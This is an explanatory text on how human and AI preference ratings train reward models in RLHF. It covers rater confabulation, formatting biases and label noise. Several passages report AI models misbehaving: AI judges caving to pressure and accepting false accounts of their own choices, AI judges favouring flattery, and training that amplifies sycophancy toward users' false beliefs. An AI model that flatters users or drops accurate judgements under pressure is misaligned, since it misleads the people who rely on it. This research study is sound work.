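AI developers also ask people which of two things they like better, on a very large scale. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, often without saying why. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score $r$. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability, much like the logistic rule for choices between homes:

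$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, raters should choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the AI system to give answers that score highly, without letting its answers change too much from before. They call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback.

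A reward model fitted this way uses only the raters' choices. If a rater prefers the better answer but is wrong about why, her mistake does no harm, so what influenced her choice matters more than whether she explains it accurately.

### Raters who defended the wrong answer

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the face-swapping trick to this task. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public ratings dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. After half of the choices, participants saw one answer alone on a new page, were told they had chosen it, and were asked to explain why. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

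Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for its specific and accurate information.

Such clear confabulation, where the justification fitted only the answer on the page, occurred in 21% of the swaps. In 34.5%, the justification fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to fit one answer better than the other ("Good response. I like it"). People who described their original choice may have remembered it and hardly read the new page, or noticed the swap and kept quiet. Nine people who had raised no objection during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

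Wu argues that raters who don't object to a swap corrupt the training data, but the website had already recorded their choices correctly before the swap. Real rating platforms don't swap answers, and many keep both on the screen. The experiment suggests that raters would rarely notice a recording error, but not that such errors are common.

Another of Wu's results is more worrying. Participants chose the same answer as Anthropic's original raters only 56.1% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. Suppose that both groups shared the same preferences but each recorded the wrong answer at random with probability $q$. They would agree whenever both were right or both were wrong:

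$$(1-q)^2 + q^2 = 0.561, \qquad q \approx 0.33$$

A third of the labels would then be wrong. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste. But raters also sometimes contradict their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs again three days later. Their "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers tested the models only on pairs where raters had called one answer "much better".

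### AI models as judges

Developers can replace human raters with AI models, so Wu also tested 15 models, all older than today's leading ones. Each model chose one answer from each of 200 pairs and explained its choices. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

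The models could look up their choices, because their explanations were still in the conversation. When Wu had them first state a choice without explaining it, four accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1, one of the four, accepted it 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. In another test, Wu described each choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Half of the 13 models in this test gave in at least 91% of the time. They were abandoning their judgements rather than failing to identify them, which matters less when developers collect only a model's first choice.

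### What wins a rating

If raters' choices reflect more than the quality of the answers, some features of the answers should predict those choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same request and adjusted for which AI model had written each one. The table gives the change in rating for each one-standard-deviation increase in a feature.

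| Feature of the answer | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 points |
| Similarity to the request | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Words of caution | +0.1 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.1 |

These effects are small compared with the gap between one person's highest and lowest ratings of answers to the same request, which was typically 52 points. Content matters too. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) found, in the same collection of ratings, that answers with more reasoning and nuance were more likely to receive the top score.

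*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes on a French government website where people compare two anonymous AI models. With other features held constant, one standard deviation more bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 11%, which would lift a 50% chance to 52.6%. More varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17% and greater length by 8%. Unlike in the stocking experiment, position made no detectable difference. The answer labelled A won 49.94% of the votes, although people who tended to pick A could have been offset by others who tended to pick B.

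None of this proves that presentation sways people, because better models may also write longer and better organised answers. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the website's ranking of models for formatting, the adjusted ranking did not agree any better with independent tests of ability.

Different groups of raters also prefer different answers. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that an answer's chance of winning on the public website LMArena was 31 percentage points lower if it refused the request. Anthropic's raters, by contrast, tended to reject answers that complied with violent or illegal requests.

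### Do the reasons match?

Chen and colleagues compared these predictors with what raters said about their choices. After each conversation, participants rated how far each of seven qualities, such as being factual or helpful, had been a reason for preferring their favourite answer. These ratings closely followed how much of each quality participants thought the answer had (standardized coefficient of .55), but barely followed measurable differences between the answers (coefficient of .045 for length).

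Longer answers also seemed more factual and informative to participants. Someone who says she chose an answer because it was informative may therefore be right about her impression but unaware that length contributed to that impression. Alternatively, the longer answer may have contained more information. Length was not among the seven qualities, so no participant had denied that it mattered.

People who brought up length themselves knew something about their own taste in it. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. The relative importance participants had assigned in advance to broad qualities such as safety and creativity did not predict how much weight they gave length.

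Movva and colleagues trained a program to find the main ways in which two answers differed, then checked its findings against 5,000 explanations that raters had written for their choices. The explanation mentioned at least one of the four differences the program had found in that pair in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random from those it had not found there. So raters often named real differences between the answers. But the program found these differences without using the raters' choices, and a rater can correctly point out that one answer uses bullet points even if they didn't affect her choice.

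### Random errors

Whether wrong labels matter depends on whether they are random or lean in one direction. Suppose that people prefer answer A with probability $P$, and that a share $q$ of the labels get flipped at random. The share of labels favouring A is then

$$(1-q)P + q(1-P) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2q)\left(P-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $q$ is below one half, the answer most people prefer still wins, but by a smaller margin. Developers then need roughly $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as many ratings to identify that answer with the same confidence.

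| Share of labels flipped | If 90% prefer A | If 60% prefer A | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 60% | 1 × |
| 10% | 82% | 58% | 1.6 × |
| 20% | 74% | 56% | 2.8 × |
| 30% | 66% | 54% | 6.3 × |
| 40% | 58% | 52% | 25 × |

This is why many raters can make up for unreliable ones. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that if a reward model ranks all answers correctly, training an AI system on it will improve the system even if the scores are wrong. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on a standard test fell only from 84% to 76% when half of its training labels were arbitrary.

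Wu flipped some of the labels in Anthropic's ratings and trained reward models of two sizes on the results. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong in the smaller model's training data, and when 33% were wrong in the larger model's. The formula's figure for closely matched answers, 25%, lies between these. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped, by 4.5 points with 30%, and by 17.4 points with 50%, when it could only guess.

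Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged over much of this range and warns that developers who check only accuracy would miss the damage. That is probably true at 10%. But the smaller model started only 17.4 points better than guessing, so a loss of 4.5 points removed about a quarter of its advantage.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The model trained with half of the labels flipped did no better than picking at random, according to a model trained on the original labels. Yet the faulty model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, which is a good reason not to judge a reward model by its own scores. The rise was inevitable, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight.

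The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score nearly destroyed what the models learned, while flipping the 30% with the largest difference did much less damage. This is surprising, since confusing two almost equally good answers should do little harm. If the result holds for other data, it is a problem for developers, because raters are least consistent on close pairs.

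### A pull in one direction

Collecting more ratings doesn't correct an error that all raters share. Suppose every rater slightly favors long answers, so that length is worth an extra 0.4 points regardless of quality. Raters will choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If the shorter answer is better by 0.3 points, they will still choose the longer one 52% of the time. A million raters would only make the 52% estimate more precise, and the reward model would learn that people want longer answers.

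Training can then exaggerate the preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this for sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with a user who is wrong. In the idealized version of training they studied, an answer's probability is multiplied by $e^{kr}$ and rescaled, where $k$ measures how hard the developers push for high scores. If half of a system's answers were long at first, and long answers score 0.4 points more but are otherwise the same, the share of long answers becomes

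$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4k}}$$

This is 60% when $k$ is 1, 88% when it is 5, and 98% when it is 10, so a mild preference among raters becomes something the system does almost every time. Shapira and colleagues show that agreement with false beliefs grows in the same way if agreeable answers score higher on average than corrections. It hardly grows if the system almost never agreed with false beliefs before.

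*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for such leanings one feature at a time. An AI model rewrote answers to be wordier, vaguer, more flattering, fuller of jargon or more like a list, and people compared 100 pairs of answers for each feature. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Across all five features, having more of the feature was slightly negatively correlated with people's choices (−.12) but positively correlated with a reward model's (.36).

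So people don't seem to like padding for its own sake, and when they rate longer answers higher elsewhere, it may be partly because those answers include useful detail. The reward models probably picked up small imbalances in their training data and gave them too much weight. For example, when only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Even random errors in the labels may make this problem worse. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from .16 with the original labels to .29 when 30% of them were flipped.

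Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could also temporarily push many raters' judgements in the same direction, which averaging would not remove. They propose tests for this but have not yet run them.

Once developers find a consistent tendency in people's ratings, they can correct for it. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena votes in which people had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the corrected votes chose the safe answer in 46% of test cases, up from 9%, and did no worse on other tests. The voters may have correctly judged that they wanted the unsafe answer, but the developers did not want to provide it.

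### What written reasons add

A bare choice shows developers only which answer a person chose. A comment such as "too long" also shows them what to change, and evidence on requests for shorter answers suggests they can take such comments seriously. But the gain may be small. When Chen and colleagues used each person's comments to predict their choices in other conversations, accuracy rose by only 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%. The ratings people gave to their reasons did not help.

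Written reasons can also reveal mistakes in the recorded choices. In Wu's experiment, 43.5% of the responses to a swap either objected to it or described the answer the person had actually chosen. By comparing each reason with the recorded choice, a developer could therefore catch some errors that the raters had not pointed out.

Developers can get some of the benefit of reasons without asking raters for them. *RationalRewards* (2026) trained a reward model on explanations that an AI model wrote for people's choices between images. This took 10 to 20 times less data, which the researchers attribute to what the AI model already knew about images. Developers who want raters' own reasons should ask for the choice first, since explaining a preference can change it, as it did with the posters.
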